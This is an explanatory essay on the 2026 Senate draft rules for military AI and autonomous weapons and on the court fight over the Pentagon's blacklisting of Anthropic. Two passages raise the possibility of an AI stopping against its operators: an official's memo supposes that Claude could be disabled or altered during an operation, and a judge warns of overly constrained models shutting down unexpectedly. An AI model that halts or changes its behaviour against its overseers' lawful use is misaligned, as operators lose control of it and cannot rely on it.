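Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee want to put stricter requirements into law. On 10 June 2026 they finished their draft of the annual defence bill. Its provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a proposal by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out the main provisions.

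| Provision in the committee's draft | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators, with adequate monitoring data | Operators who can't tell what the weapon is doing |
| A method of intervening or terminating | A failing weapon that nobody can stop |
| Fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control | Faulty automation |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Errors that nobody can explain afterwards |
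| Tests in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries | Good results that hold only in friendly conditions |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Lessons that stay within one unit or company |

The requirement for supervision is stricter than the directive, which permits weapons that nobody can watch. If Congress enacted it without exceptions, it would seem to ban drones that fly with no link to an operator. Much would depend on the details, since a manufacturer could argue that a self-destruct timer is a method of termination. The draft also forbids using autonomy or AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It does not reject autonomous weapons in general, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

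Manual control is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 2009 the airspeed indicators on an Air France airliner froze over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Scharre recounts that they identified the failure within eleven seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and the crash killed all 228 people on board. An operator who takes over a weapon during an attack may be just as confused, so it is often more useful to require something simpler, a way to stop the weapon.

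The repository of near misses could be especially valuable. If units reported the errors they caught as well as the ones they missed, the Pentagon could estimate how often human checks catch errors. Crews would have to believe that reporting a near miss wouldn't end their careers. The Pentagon would also have to protect the records, since a list of known failures would be useful to an enemy.

The bill gives the job of checking these weapons to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose testers found many of the security flaws in American weapons. But the Arms Control Association reports that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If the number of trials fell in proportion, a programme of 30,000 trials would shrink to 10,000. If the weapon made no errors in those trials, testers could rule out error rates above 3 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 10,000.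 The office might instead test fewer weapons or run fewer hostile trials, which need skilled people and are easy to postpone.

The Pentagon is moving quickly to field the weapons. Vincent reports that its leaders set deadlines for organising the Autonomous Warfare Command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. The Senate committee had also called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the disagreement is more about how much checking such forces need than about whether to build them.

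The committee's text is a recommendation, and both chambers have to agree on the final bill. The text had not become law by early December 2026. Until it does, the Pentagon can meet its own directive with a weapon that the committee's draft might forbid.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether today's AI models are reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and about whether a supplier may have a say in that decision. Emil Michael explained the quarrel with his story about a hypersonic missile.

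In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on its AI model, Claude, and permit "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up all but two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive said the Pentagon's last contract offer had made "virtually no progress" on either.

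Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary guardrails didn't exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

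Anthropic's claim that its own product is unreliable is more believable because making it means giving up sales. But Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect, and it based its judgement on its own training and testing. The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any such model in an autonomous weapon. The two sides were therefore arguing about permission for future uses, and there was no particular weapon whose test results could settle the dispute.

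Hegseth objected mainly to a company being able to refuse that permission. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Three days later he wrote that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

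Amodei had already said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never tried to limit particular operations. But Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that was the offer, the objection is reasonable, because an officer with 90 seconds to stop a missile wouldn't have time to call a supplier for permission.

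In his official risk memo, Michael went further, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company could do so. Anthropic has no access to the models once the Pentagon has them, can't see what soldiers ask them, and could enforce its restrictions only through the contract. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

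According to Lin's ruling, Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use. If the Pentagon put such a model in a weapon, a record of 30,000 faultless trials would apply only to the version tested.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A federal appeals court took a similar view on 25 September in a separate case under a different law, ruling two to one that the Pentagon's decision was reasonable, according to Reuters' *US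 appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

Katsas is concerned about a weapon that stops when its owner needs it, and Amodei about one that attacks when it shouldn't. Designers weigh the same two failures when they choose what a weapon does after losing its link. Tests could show how likely each failure is, but not who should decide how much risk to accept. Neither court had to say how reliable an AI model must be before a weapon may use it. If Congress set a standard and an independent office did the testing, the Pentagon would depend less on a supplier's judgement, and a supplier would have less reason to write its own limits into a contract, though it could still refuse to sell.

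In practice, the Pentagon has mostly prevailed. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). By 10 September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026).

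On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recorded the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.
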